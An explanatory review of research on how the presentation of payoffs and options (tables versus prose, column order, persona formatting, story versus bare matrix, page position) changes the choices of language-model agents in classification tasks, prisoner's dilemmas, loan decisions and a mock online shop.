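# How the presentation of payoffs and options changes the decisions of AI agents

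## What does it mean for a choice to depend on presentation?

A choice depends on presentation when a decision-maker picks different options under different descriptions of the same problem. Psychologists have studied this effect in people for decades, mostly as "framing". Researchers now study it in AI systems too, because people have begun to let those systems choose for them.

Take a choice between two gambles. As a table it looks like this:

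| Option | Probability | Payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Option 1 | 70% | $100 |
| Option 1 | 30% | $0 |
| Option 2 | 100% | $60 |

Written as a sentence, the table becomes "Option 1 gives a 70% chance of $100 and a 30% chance of nothing, while option 2 gives $60 for certain." The two versions differ only in layout and wording. Both present the same options in the same order, with the same sums and probabilities, so a reader could rebuild either version from the other without guessing.

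A payoff is what a decision-maker gets from an outcome, here a sum of money. The expected value of an option is its average payoff over many repetitions, calculated by multiplying each payoff by its probability and adding the results. Option 1 has an expected value of 0.7 × $100 + 0.3 × $0 = $70, and option 2 has an expected value of $60. Someone who cares only about the average takes option 1. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik, 2026) calls such a decision-maker *economicus* and compares 20 AI models with it. A cautious person may rationally prefer the sure $60. But if someone chooses option 1 when reading the table and option 2 when reading the sentence, no single attitude to risk explains both choices.

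A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict what comes next, and it writes by adding one short piece of text, called a token, at a time. A vision-language model also takes images, so it could receive the two gambles as a picture of a table or as a bar chart. An agent, as used here, is a language model that chooses or acts on someone's behalf, often through software tools. For example, it might compare flights and then book one. Usually nobody has thought much about how the agent's options will look. One airline's software may return a list of fields, while another's returns a paragraph of sales copy. If the layout changes the agent's choice, the traveller ends up on a different flight for reasons unrelated to the flights themselves.

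### The prisoner's dilemma

Many experiments use a game instead of a gamble. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. In the table below, the first number in each cell is your payoff and the second is the other player's.

| | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| You cooperate | 3 / 3 | 0 / 5 |
| You defect | 5 / 0 | 1 / 1 |

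In the prisoner's dilemma, defecting earns you 5 instead of 3 if the other player cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the other player defects. Defecting therefore earns more whatever the other player does, but two players who both defect get 1 each when they could have had 3 each by cooperating. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) lists these payoffs as the canonical version of the game.

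The prisoner's dilemma suits research on presentation because its four pairs of payoffs fit into a table, a paragraph or a picture, and because there is a real case for either move. But the payoffs need checking from one study to the next. Ong (2026), in *The Effects of Visual Priming on Cooperative Behavior in Vision-Language Models*, stated them as dollars lost. Each player loses 1 if both cooperate and 3 if both defect; if only one cooperates, that player loses 5 and the other loses nothing. Subtracting each loss from 5 gives 4 each for mutual cooperation, 2 each for mutual defection, and 0 against 5 when only one cooperates. This is still a prisoner's dilemma, but not the canonical one, in which mutual cooperation is worth 3. A difference between Ong's cooperation rates and another study's could come from either the payoffs or the presentation, so comparisons within a single study are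 safer.

### Decision invariance

Economists traditionally model a decision-maker's choice, c(A), as depending only on A, the set of available options. In *(A, f)*, Salant and Rubinstein (2008) added the frame f, which stands for anything observable that is "irrelevant in the rational assessment of the alternatives" but still affects the choice. Their examples include the order of candidates on a ballot and the option that an online retailer marks as the default. The extended choice function c(A, f) gives the option that the decision-maker takes from A when the options appear in frame f.

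With this notation, decision invariance takes one line. If f and g present the same option set A equivalently, then

c(A, f) = c(A, g).

In the opening example, A contains the two gambles, f presents them as a table, and g presents them as a sentence. An invariant decision-maker may take either gamble but must take the same one under both presentations.

Invariance can fail even when an agent is working properly. Salant and Rubinstein discuss satisficing, a rule from the economist Herbert Simon in which the agent goes down a list and takes the first item whose value exceeds some threshold. If the threshold is an expected value of $50, both gambles exceed it, so a satisficer takes whichever is listed first. This is sensible when looking at options takes time, but it violates the equation above because reversing the order of the list changes the choice.

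Language models need a version of the condition that allows for chance, because many of them do not answer the same request the same way every time. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, set out the mechanism. Before writing a token, the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. If x is the whole prompt and u_i(x) is the score of token i, the probability of writing that token is

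P(i | x, τ) = exp(u_i(x)/τ) / Σ_j exp(u_j(x)/τ).

The temperature τ controls how random the model's answers are. Suppose only the answers "1" and "2" have any real probability, and the score of "1" is one unit higher. At a temperature of 1, the model answers "1" about 73% of the time. At 0.5 it does so about 88% of the time, and near zero it almost always does. Decision invariance then means that the model is equally likely to choose option 1 under f and under g.

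The formula doesn't guarantee that, because the scores depend on x, which is the entire prompt, including its column headings and commas, and not just the option set. Buchanan and Foster therefore treat the rules of rational choice as restrictions to test on each model, rather than expecting them to follow from how such models work.

Invariance is so basic to standard decision theory that theorists seldom state it. *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1986) states that "different representations of the same choice problem should yield the same preference." A theory that treats a gamble as a set of payoffs with probabilities does not distinguish between figures presented in a table and the same figures presented in a sentence. Theorists had responded to conflicting evidence about human choice by giving up other principles, such as transitivity (if you prefer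 a to b and b to c, you prefer a to c). They had kept invariance and dominance, the rule that one should never take an option that is worse in some circumstances and better in none.

*The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1981) reports the best-known human violation. Students were asked to imagine that the United States was preparing for a disease that would kill 600 people. One group of 152 chose between a programme that would save 200 people and a programme with a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. In this group, 72% chose the certain option. A second group of 155 chose between the same programmes described in terms of deaths. Under the first, 400 people would die, and under the second, there was a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. In this group, 22% chose the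 certain option.

Saving 200 people out of 600 means that 400 die, so only the wording changed. The expected number of survivors is 200 under every programme, so expected value gives no reason to prefer one over another. Support for the certain option still fell by 50 percentage points. Each student saw only one version, so the experiment shows a difference between two groups, not a change in any one student's choice. Language models are easier to test than people in this respect, because an experimenter can send both versions to the same model in separate sessions, and the model answers the second with no memory of the first.

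A failure of invariance can cost money by anyone's standards, cautious or bold, even if nobody is worse off for preferring certainty when outcomes are described as lives saved and a gamble when they are described as lives lost. In another problem from the 1981 paper, Tversky and Kahneman gave 150 people two decisions at once. In the first, 84% preferred a sure gain of $240 to a 25% chance of $1,000. In the second, 87% preferred a 75% chance of losing $1,000 to a sure loss of $750. The two popular choices together, which 73% of the respondents made, amount to a 25% chance of winning $240 and a 75% chance of losing $760. The opposite pair, which 3% made, amounts to a 25% chance of winning $250 and a 75% chance of losing $750, so it is $10 better whatever happens. When 86 other people saw the sums already combined, all of them chose the better pair.

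Tversky and Kahneman also described two ways to secure invariance. A decision-maker could convert every description into one standard form before evaluating it, for example by restating all deaths as survivals. It could also rank options by expected value alone, so that wording would not affect the ranking. They concluded that people do neither of their own accord.

### Three kinds of change

Experimenters alter prompts in ways that look much alike on the page but mean quite different things when the choice changes.

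An equivalent rewriting keeps every option, payoff and probability, so that the original can be recovered from it. For *Typed Decision Models on Tabular Data*, Zhang, Ye and Zha (2026) sent tables to seven models under 21 types of rewriting, and checked that every cell and heading had survived by reconstructing the original request from the rewritten one. Reordering the rows of a table can still change whether a claim about the "first" entry is true, so they left such claims out when they analysed changes to the table. In a simpler example, Buchanan and Foster present the same portfolio once as a full sentence about its expected return and standard deviation, and once as a compact line with two equals signs. If a model's choice changes between the two versions, the change can't be due to the options' content.

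Some rewritings of a choice look equivalent but omit information that an agent may need to decide. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) gives models a prisoner's dilemma either with its point values (2 each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection, 3 against 0 otherwise) or as two ranked lists of outcomes without numbers. The ranking is enough to show that defecting scores more against any fixed move by the other player. But an agent needs the numbers if it expects the other player to match its own choice with probability p and counts this in favour of cooperating. With the study's payoffs, such an agent expects 2p points from cooperation and 3 − 2p from defection, so it cooperates when p is above 75%. With the canonical payoffs, the threshold is 5/7, or about 71%. An agent with p at 73% should therefore defect in the study's game and cooperate in the canonical one, even though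 both games produce the same ranked lists.

Another kind of change adds a cue that may carry information. A "best-seller" badge in an online shop doesn't change the product or its price, but it suggests that many other buyers chose the product, which gives a hurried shopper some reason to consider it. Salant and Rubinstein warn against treating relevant information as a frame. In their example, a matchmaker must choose a husband from a set of men. The right choice depends on who the bride is, so her identity is part of the problem and not a way of presenting it. Changing a choice in response to an added cue is therefore not necessarily a mistake, and whether an agent ought to ignore such cues is a separate question.

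A prompt can contain cues that go unnoticed. *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (2026) uses the canonical prisoner's dilemma, but its prompt also states the game's Nash equilibrium, the outcome where neither player can gain by changing only their own choice. The paper discusses this as a confound, since a model may be reacting to that statement rather than to the payoffs.

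Removing information raises the same difficulty as adding it. *Deceptively Framed Lotteries in Consumer Markets* (2025) considers a seller who may describe one lottery in two ways. The first description gives a 60% chance of nothing, a 39% chance of 10 coins and a 1% chance of 180 coins, for an expected value of 5.7 coins. The second merges the prizes into a 40% chance of "either 10 coins or 180 coins". The second description is true, but it omits the probability of each prize, so a buyer can't work out the first description from it. A buyer who assumed that the two prizes were equally likely would calculate an expected value of 38 coins.

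It is not always clear whether a change in presentation is a rewriting or a cue. Ong showed models the same payoff matrix with mutual cooperation shaded green and mutual defection red, and then with the colours swapped. Every number stays legible, so the matrix passes the recovery test. Yet people often use green to recommend and red to warn, and a model could take the shading for advice. Wording poses a similar problem. *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models* (2026) gave 82 models two versions of a group vote, which it describes as logically equivalent. Models chose a given option in 4.3% of answers to one version and 68.8% of answers to the other, a larger swing than in the disease problem. But one prompt emphasised the risk to the individual and the other had a cooperative tone, and such emphasis can hint at the answer the person asking wants.

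The last kind of change alters the payoffs themselves. In the prisoner's dilemma variants of *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, the reward for defecting against a cooperator rises from 5 to 6 or 7. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) multiplies every payoff by a common factor, so that at a factor of 0.1 a penalty of 10 becomes 1. An agent that looks only at expected value would make the same choices at any scale, but the stakes have really changed, and it isn't irrational to behave differently when less is at risk. Writing $10 as 1,000 cents, by contrast, is an equivalent rewriting, because the payoff stays the same even though the number is a hundred times larger.

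Later sections mark which of these changes each study made: a rewriting, a cue or a change of payoffs.

### Counting changed decisions

Zhang and colleagues count a decision as flipped when it differs from the decision under the original request. Some decisions flip even when the request stays the same, because of the sampling temperature. They therefore report a re-send rate, the share of decisions that change when the identical request is sent again, and compare the share that flip under each rewriting with it.

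Suppose an agent makes 100 decisions. When the experimenter re-sends the identical requests, 4 decisions change. When the experimenter then reverses the order of the options, 15 change. About 4 of those 15 would probably have changed anyway, so the new order accounts for roughly 11 percentage points. If we treat the two counts as separate samples, the 95% interval is about 3 to 19 points. The order therefore very likely matters, but 100 decisions are too few to measure its effect precisely.

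A model that always repeats its decision when given an identical request can still change that decision when the presentation changes. GPT-6 Luna Decisions, an OpenAI model that returns a probability for each permitted answer instead of writing text, repeated its decision whenever Zhang and colleagues re-sent an identical request, but it changed 23% of its classifications of table rows when they reversed the options. Totals can also hide changes in individual decisions. If 8 of the 15 changed decisions moved from option 1 to option 2 and 7 moved the other way, the overall share for option 1 would fall by only one percentage point.

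Experimenters use counterbalancing, showing each option equally often in each position or under each label, so that a habit of picking one position isn't mistaken for a preference for an option. This keeps the habit from distorting the average, but the average can still mislead in another way. The table shows how four imaginary agents choose between options X and Y.

| Agent | Choice when X comes first | Choice when Y comes first | Overall share for X |
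|---|---|---|---|
| Always prefers X | X | X | 100% |
| Always takes the first option | X | Y | 50% |
| Always takes the last option | Y | X | 50% |
| Tosses a fair coin | X half the time | X half the time | 50% |

Three of these agents score 50% and look indifferent, but two of them always choose by position in the list. Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, found this problem when re-analysing an experiment in which older language models, including GPT-4, Llama 3.1 70B and Mixtral 8x22B, chose between two descriptions of the same item. Each pair was shown in both orders. In the 27 runs that recorded position, order alone determined the choice on between 8% and 84% of items, with a median of 40%. This pulls scores toward 50%. For example, an agent that goes by position on 40% of items and chooses X on 90% of the rest will score 0.4 × 50% + 0.6 × 90% = 74%, so its preference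 looks weaker than it is.

Researchers disagree about what an "always first" pattern means. *Utility Engineering* (2025) interprets it as how a model expresses indifference when a prompt forces a choice, and reports that averaging over both orders fits the model's other choices much better. Buchanan and Foster's results also support this interpretation. They tested seven open-weight models (Qwen 3 and Llama 3.1 in two sizes each, Gemma 2, Gemma 4 and Ministral 3) on pairs of portfolios in both orders. Position determined none of the 1,260 choices in which one portfolio was plainly better, 14% of those that traded a higher return against a higher risk, and 42% of those in which the model's estimated preferences rated the two as equal.

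This makes indifference a plausible reading for near-ties, but a 50% score doesn't establish it. The satisficer with a $50 threshold also takes the first of the two gambles every time, and Salant and Rubinstein use that rule to show that apparent indifference may hide a real ranking. Someone who wanted to help the satisficer would put the better option higher on the list, though a seller could put the more profitable one there instead.

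Measuring choices separately for each order distinguishes the coin-tosser from the "always first" agent. Ge and colleagues take the probability of choosing a given option in each order, subtract the lowest from the highest, average the difference over all problems and subtract that average from 1. The coin-tosser chooses X half the time in either order, so it scores 1. The agent that always takes the first option chooses X every time X is listed first and never when it is listed second, so it scores 0.

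## Do agents choose differently when the same information comes as a table, a list or prose?

Many agents choose differently when the same information comes in a different format, but the size of the effect depends on the model and on what the experimenter rewrites. The clearest evidence comes from Zhang and colleagues, who in October 2026 gave seven models the same questions about tables in many layouts.

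### One row of data in five formats

Three of the seven models write their answers as text: OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B and Meta's Llama-3.3-70B. The other four are decision models, which return probabilities instead: GPT-6 Luna Decisions, TypeSafe's Jev, Cloudflare's Clef and the open-weight Kev-27B.

All seven models did three tasks. In row classification, they assigned classes to 3,481 rows from ten datasets. In one dataset, each row describes a blood donor with four numbers, headed Recency, Frequency, Monetary and Time, and the model answers yes or no. In fact verification, the models judged whether each of 2,000 claims was supported by the table it described. In anomaly detection, they marked 5,059 samples as normal or anomalous after reading statistics about normal ones.

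The original classification request describes the columns and then gives the row as a bare array of values, [21.0, 3.0, 750.0, 70.0]. Zhang and colleagues rewrote the array as a list with one line per column ("Recency: 21.0"), as sentences ("The Recency is 21.0"), as a JSON object and as a Markdown table. JSON, a format for exchanging data between programs, pairs each name with its value, and Markdown draws a table in plain text with vertical bars between the cells. In two more rewrites, the researchers shuffled or reversed the columns but kept each value with its name and description. All six rewrites passed the recovery test from the previous section, so they neither added nor removed information.

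The table gives the percentage of row classifications that changed.

| Model | Identical request re-sent | Four other formats | Two other column orders | At least one of the six rewrites | Most that randomness could explain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 4.7 | 12.8–15.0 | 15.9–17.5 | 33.8 | 25.3 |
| Clef | 1.6 | 11.8–14.3 | 15.0–17.6 | 31.7 | 9.0 |
| Kev-27B | 0.6 | 14.0–17.0 | 15.6–15.7 | 32.2 | 3.6 |
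| GPT-6 Luna Decisions | 0.0 | 17.2–18.3 | 18.5–19.9 | 39.6 | 0.0 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 13.3 | 17.4–17.7 | 20.1–23.1 | 42.8 | 57.5 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 1.1 | 12.4–18.4 | 15.2–20.4 | 31.8 | 6.2 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.4 | 15.6–21.3 | 15.1–17.2 | 35.5 | 2.4 |

Changing the format altered between 12% and 21% of classifications, and reordering the columns altered between 15% and 23%. For most models, these figures are many times the share of decisions that changed when the model received the identical request again. The exception is GPT-6 Luna, which ran at a temperature of 1 and changed 13% of its decisions on a repeated request, so the format accounts for only about 4 of its 17 or 18 percentage points of change.

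Six rewrites give a decision six chances to change, which is why the share that changed at least once needs a baseline of its own. If re-sending changes a share p of decisions, and each of k rewrites changed decisions independently at that same rate, then a share

1 − (1 − p)^k

would change at least once. For Clef, with p at 1.6% and k at 6, that is about 9%, well below the 32% observed. For GPT-6 Luna it is 58%, which is more than the 43% observed, so randomness alone could account for that model's figure. The formula tends to overstate the role of randomness, because the same borderline rows change again and again.

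Layout mattered less in fact verification. Rewriting the table in Markdown, CSV, JSON or HTML changed between 3% and 10% of verdicts for the six models other than GPT-6 Luna. Transposing the table, so that each line held a column, changed 8% to 17% of their verdicts. It also lowered the accuracy of all seven models by about 2 to 8 points, even though the table still contained the same information.

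### How decisions can change while accuracy stays level

Suppose a model answers yes or no about 200 rows, first in one format and then in another.

| | Right in the new format | Wrong in the new format | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right in the original format | 106 | 14 | 120 |
| Wrong in the original format | 16 | 64 | 80 |
| Total | 122 | 78 | 200 |

The model changed its answer on 14 + 16 = 30 rows, or 15%, but its accuracy went from 60% to 61%. The change in format would have given 30 people a different answer, and accuracy alone barely shows this effect.

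Writing the rows as JSON changed 17% of Kev-27B's classifications and raised its Macro-F1 from 55.2 to 56.0. Macro-F1 is a score out of 100 that balances, for each class, how many of the class's rows the model finds against how often it is right when it names that class. Other models gained more from JSON. Qwen3.8-27B, for example, rose from 52.2 to 59.6. The bare array was the weakest format for six of the seven models. Some of the changed decisions were therefore corrections.

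The researchers also tried removing information by giving the values without their column names. This altered 23% of Qwen3.8-27B's classifications, not many more than the 17% that changed with JSON, but its Macro-F1 fell to 39.7. Reporting only the number of changed decisions or only the change in score can therefore mislead readers.

Decisions changed mostly when the model was less confident. Among the quarter of rows about which a decision model was most confident, only 1% to 3% of decisions changed under any of the six rewrites, compared with 77% to 81% among the least confident quarter. Asking again in other formats about only the least confident quarter gave the decision models most of the improvement they got from asking again about every row.

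The order of the questions in a request can also affect decisions. The decision models receive 16 rows at a time, each describing a person, with a separate question about each row. Shuffling the questions changed 15% of Clef's classifications, although the information in each row stayed the same. For the other three decision models, shuffling changed no more classifications than re-sending the same request did, or only slightly more.

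None of these tasks involves choosing between payoffs. A classification has a right answer, the model gains nothing by giving it, and no attitude to risk could justify a different one. The results show that layout affects how models use a table, which any agent comparing options in a table must also do. But the tasks didn't measure how often a different layout would change such an agent's choice, such as which flight it books.

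### Loan applications

Classification is closer to a real decision when it determines whether someone gets a loan. In *Accept or Deny?*, Azime, Kanubala and colleagues (2025) had ten language models assess loan applicants from Ghana, Germany and the United States. The datasets held 614, 1,000 and 1,451 applicants, and the researchers set aside a fifth of each for testing. All the models are now old. Eight were versions of Llama 3 and Gemma 2, and the other two were FinMA models, trained on financial text.

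The researchers wrote each application in seven formats: JSON, a list, simple sentences, HTML, LaTeX, and two formats from earlier research, GReaT and LIFT. GReaT is a series of phrases such as "age is 32", while LIFT is an ordinary sentence about "a 32-year-old female" who wants a 48-month loan for education. In the paper's example, both include all the applicant's details and differ only in wording.

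No format was best on every dataset. On the Ghanaian data, Gemma-2-9b-it with the GReaT format and Llama-3-70B-Instruct with the LIFT format did best. On the German data, the FinMA models scored highest when the data came as lists or simple sentences. On the American data, Gemma-2-27b-it did best in every format except LIFT. GReaT and LIFT sometimes raised the models' scores, but they also widened the gap in how the models treated men and women.

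The format may have swayed the models easily because they were close to guessing. With JSON, none of the ten models beat a simple logistic regression, and most did no better than a rule that gives every applicant the same answer. When Azime and colleagues added up to eight worked examples to the prompt, scores rose and differed only modestly between formats. They also compared scores without counting changed decisions, so the format may have affected many more applicants than the scores show, as in the example with 200 rows.

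### Records of earlier rounds

In *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested different ways of writing the record of past rounds that agents see in a repeated game. The game was a ten-round prisoner's dilemma with the canonical payoffs. Two copies of the same model played each other 30 times in each condition. The models were DeepSeek V3.2, GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5.

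The record presented the same moves and payoffs either as a table with one row per round or as a series of sentences. Switching from the table to the sentences lowered GPT-5.2's cooperation rate by 6.2 percentage points and changed the rates of Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek V3.2 by less than one percentage point. Gemini 2.5 Flash's rate rose by 9.0 percentage points, but with so few runs this increase could be chance.

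Gemini's largest difference, 13.8 points, was between the bare table and a narrative with summary statistics, such as each player's cooperation rate. It was also not statistically significant. This comparison changes more than the format. A reader could calculate the statistics from the record, but including them spares the model the arithmetic and draws attention to how often each side has cooperated.

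Goodyear, Guo and Johari (2025), in *The Effect of State Representation on LLM Agent Behavior*, found that the record mattered a good deal in a different game. Their agents repeatedly chose between routes through a small road network, where a route becomes slower as more agents take it. The researchers combined three design choices to produce eight versions of the record:

- the whole conversation so far, or a running summary, typically a table;
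- the agent's payoff in each round, or its regret, meaning how much more the best route would have paid;
- the agent's own past routes only, or everybody's.

Play was steadier and closer to the Nash equilibrium when agents saw a summary rather than the conversation, regrets rather than payoffs, or less information about other agents. These differences aren't all effects of presentation, because the conditions also changed what the agents knew. An agent that sees a payoff of 60 can't tell from that number whether another route would have earned more, but one that sees a regret of 70 can. Leaving out the other agents' routes removes information. Replacing the conversation with a summary is closest to a change of format, but the summary drops the explanations that the agent wrote in earlier rounds.

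### The same persona as prose, bullets or a table

Ye and colleagues found the largest effect when they changed the format of the persona, a short description of the character each agent should play, which contains no payoffs. The prose version described a strategic participant who maximises long-term payoff, looks for patterns to exploit in the opponent's behaviour and adjusts its strategy accordingly. They also wrote the persona as four bullet points and as a two-column table.

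Two copies of GPT-5.2 cooperated 98.2% of the time when their persona was written as prose, 97% when it was a table, and 23.0% when it was bullet points. The drop from prose to bullet points was 75.2 percentage points (95% interval 62.0 to 88.3). Each agent's average payoff also fell by about 1.5 points a round between those two formats, in a game where mutual cooperation pays 3.

The three personas were not worded identically, although the bulleted version leaves out nothing of substance from the prose. The prose ends by telling the agent to seek an advantage "while staying competitive", whereas the bulleted version makes this a separate instruction, "Stay strategic and competitive", on the same level as the instruction to maximise payoff. A model could reasonably read the bullets as putting slightly more weight on competition.

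The bullets and the table are a better comparison because they contain the same four instructions in identical words. The table only adds a label to each: Goal, Observation focus, Strategy and Style. Perhaps "Style" makes competitiveness sound less like an aim and more like a way of playing. Still, four labels hardly seem to justify a move from 23% to 97% cooperation. Claude Haiku 4.5 made a similar jump of 63 points.

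The effect of tables and bullets on cooperation varied by model. GPT-5.2 cooperated about as often with the table as with prose, while Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated about 36 points less with either the table or bullets than with prose. DeepSeek V3.2's cooperation rate never changed by more than 8 points between formats. The software recorded a defection when it could not read a reply after one retry, so a format that led to more unreadable replies would make models look less cooperative than they were.

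The researchers also reworded the rules of the game. A moral version, which contrasts cooperating fairly with exploiting the other person, raised GPT-5.2's cooperation by 19.3 points. Another version calls defection the "riskier" choice, although a defector always earns at least 1 point and a cooperator can earn 0. Both versions add cues, and the second adds a false one, so a model that responds to them may still recognise that the game is the same.

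### How play between two models changes the effect

Ye and colleagues also had each model play against four simple programs. One always cooperated, one always defected, one chose at random, and one, tit-for-tat, copied the model's previous move. They measured how much the persona's format changed the model's cooperation with each program, ignoring the direction, and averaged the four results. They compared this average with the change when two copies of the model played each other, both in percentage points.

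| Model | Prose to bullets, simple programs | Prose to bullets, two copies | Prose to table, simple programs | Prose to table, two copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 27.1 | 75.2 | 58.9 | 1.2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31.5 | 77.7 | 42.9 | 14.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 7.0 | 35.7 | 7.4 | 36.0 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 10.1 | 1.3 | 5.5 | 7.7 |

For three of the models, the difference between prose and bullets was larger when two copies played each other. Retaliation is a likely reason. Suppose a new format leads an agent to defect unprompted in 5% of rounds. Against a program that always cooperates, the agent still cooperates 95% of the time. But when two such agents play ten rounds, there are 20 occasions for an unprompted defection, and the chance that none occurs is 0.95^20, or about 36%. If both agents punish defection, most games will include retaliation.

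The opposite also happened with GPT-5.2, which behaved very differently with the prose persona and the table when it faced the simple programs, but almost the same when it faced a copy of itself. Testing it only against programs would have overstated the effect of the table between copies and understated the effect of the bullets.

The two conditions differ in their prompts as well as in the opponent's behaviour. When an agent plays a program, the prompt describes the opponent as following a fixed policy that the agent doesn't know. When two agents play each other, the prompt describes the other player as a model with the same prompt framing, which gives each agent some reason to expect the other to choose as it does. Part of the amplification or damping may come from this description and not from the play itself.

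In a second experiment, 100 agents with fixed views on AI regulation posted, replied and reposted for 15 rounds on a simulated social network. The bulleted persona gave an agent's view as a number from −2 to 2 with a key, and the prose persona described it in words. With the prose persona, GPT-5.2 agents directed about 5 percentage points more of their interactions at agents with different views, and the network looked less like an echo chamber. DeepSeek V4 Flash agents directed about 7 points less. Researchers using these simulations to study polarisation could therefore reach different conclusions depending on the format of the personas.

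### Payoffs as numbers, rankings or stories

The studies so far mostly left the payoffs alone. Two others changed how the payoffs themselves appeared, and both changed the information as well.

*Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* presents the prisoner's dilemma either in points or as ranked lists. It also tells each agent how similar the other player's decision-making is to its own, in steps from 0% to 100%. Five models (Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5.4 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma 4 31B) each answered ten times at every step.

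The ranked lists omit the payoffs used to calculate the 75% threshold in the previous section. That threshold assumed that a player who doesn't match the agent's move makes the opposite one. If the other player instead cooperates with probability b when the agent cooperates, and always defects when the agent defects, then cooperating earns 2b on average and defecting earns 1, so the threshold is 50%. If each player also receives 3 more points whenever the other cooperates, mutual cooperation is worth 5 and the threshold falls to 20%, although the ranking of the outcomes is the same.

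The models did respond to such numbers. With the original points, Gemini, DeepSeek and Gemma reached full cooperation at a stated similarity of between 60% and 80%. When cooperation brought larger gains, they were already close to full cooperation at between 10% and 30%.

With ranked lists, the models followed much the same pattern as with the original points, except that they cooperated far less at the similarity levels where they were switching from defection to cooperation. Their written reasoning suggests that the pattern persisted because they replaced the rankings with their own numbers, usually the standard payoffs for a prisoner's dilemma, which the experimenters had also used. Substituting those payoffs would have misled an agent in the game with a threshold of 20%.

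Cobben, Huang and colleagues (2026) went further in *GT-HARMBENCH* by also testing models on payoffs with no story around them. They used GPT-5.1 to write 1,535 stories in which two parties face an AI-related risk, 490 of them prisoner's dilemmas. In one, a defence minister must decide whether to accept limits on autonomous weapons or speed up their development, while a rival state makes the same decision. The models saw each situation as a story, as a story with numerical payoffs, or as a bare payoff matrix with options called Action A and Action B. Each model played both sides.

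In the prisoner's dilemmas, the 14 models that saw both the stories and the bare matrices reached mutual cooperation in about 50% of the stories and about 3% of the matrices. Claude 4.5 Opus went from 98% to zero. GPT-4o went from 79% to 29% and was the only model to reach mutual cooperation in more than 10% of the matrices. Chance variation is far too small to explain this drop. When Cobben and colleagues ran 13 of the models five times on a sample of the stories, an average of 92% of the answers matched the most common outcome for their story.

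The numbers alone don't explain it either. Adding payoffs to the stories lowered the share of socially best outcomes by an average of 10.6 points across the prisoner's dilemma and Chicken, a game in which two drivers head towards each other and each hopes the other will swerve. For the GPT-5 models, Gemini 3 Flash and two small models, the share fell by 15 to 30 points. Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 70B hardly changed when the numbers appeared beside the story, but they almost stopped cooperating in the prisoner's dilemma when the story was removed.

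This is a large effect, but it isn't evidence that the models failed to recognise equivalent presentations, because the matrix adds exact numbers and removes everything else that was at stake in the story. An arms race, for example, endangers people who are not players in the game, so an agent that cares about them has a reason to cooperate that is missing when the option is just called "Action A". The result does undermine the use of bare matrices to predict how a model will act in a described situation. In a test with matrices alone, Claude 4.5 Opus and Grok 4.1 Fast would have looked equally uncooperative, although Claude cooperated in 98% of the stories and Grok in 2%.

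The bare matrix did not worsen results in every game. In Chicken, the average result barely changed. In simple coordination games, where two players succeed by picking the same option, the matrix raised the success rate by 18 points. Models playing these games tend to take whichever option comes first, which works well as long as both players see the options in the same order.

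## Does the order or the name of an option change the choice?

Both the order and the name of an option can change the choice, and the two effects are easy to confuse. Experimenters usually list option A first, so a model that keeps answering "A" may be favouring either the letter or the position. Taking the first option helped models in the coordination games at the end of the previous section. But when an agent shops for someone, the same habit makes it buy whichever product the shop lists first.

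### Eight products on a page

Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025), in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, built a mock online shop to test what shopping agents respond to. The shop is a single page showing eight products in two rows of four. The agent, a vision-language model, receives a screenshot and a request to choose a good product for a typical person, then puts one product in the cart. The products come from Amazon listings in eight categories, including toothpaste, staplers and washing machines.

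For each category, the researchers generated 500 versions of the page, randomly varying the products' positions, prices, ratings, review counts and badges. Each product was equally likely to appear in any position, so better products can't explain any preference agents show for the top row. Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, all models from 2025, each made between 3,756 and 3,953 choices.

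Allouah and colleagues then estimated how much each feature of a listing adds to its score. Their model turns scores into probabilities using the token formula from the first section, with products in place of tokens and a temperature of 1.

Adding β to a product's score multiplies the odds that the agent chooses it by e^β. For Claude Sonnet 4, being in the top row adds 1.224 to a product's score, which multiplies the odds by about 3.4. An extra 0.1 in star rating adds 0.491, so being in the top row has the same effect as an extra quarter of a star, and it offsets roughly a doubling of the price. The effect equals about an eighth of a star for GPT-4.1 and a sixteenth for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

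If the eight products were identical, an agent that ignored position would choose each 12.5% of the time. The table shows the percentages the estimates imply instead.

| Model | Row | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Top | 11.5 | 27.0 | 23.4 | 15.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Bottom | 3.4 | 7.9 | 6.9 | 4.5 |
| GPT-4.1 | Top | 37.4 | 12.4 | 12.0 | 12.2 |
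| GPT-4.1 | Bottom | 13.1 | 4.4 | 4.2 | 4.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Top | 13.1 | 8.1 | 20.1 | 17.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Bottom | 9.3 | 5.8 | 14.3 | 12.1 |

All three models favour the top row, but they differ in which columns they favour, so a seller can't buy a position that is best for every agent. The top left corner gets 37% of GPT-4.1's purchases and slightly less than an even share of Claude Sonnet 4's.

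Shuffling products leaves the decision problem unchanged only if their order carries no information. Real shops often put popular or relevant products first, and nobody told these agents that the order was random. The agents may have treated an early position as a recommendation, which fits GPT-4.1's preference for the top left corner. This doesn't easily explain why Claude Sonnet 4 preferred the second column to the first.

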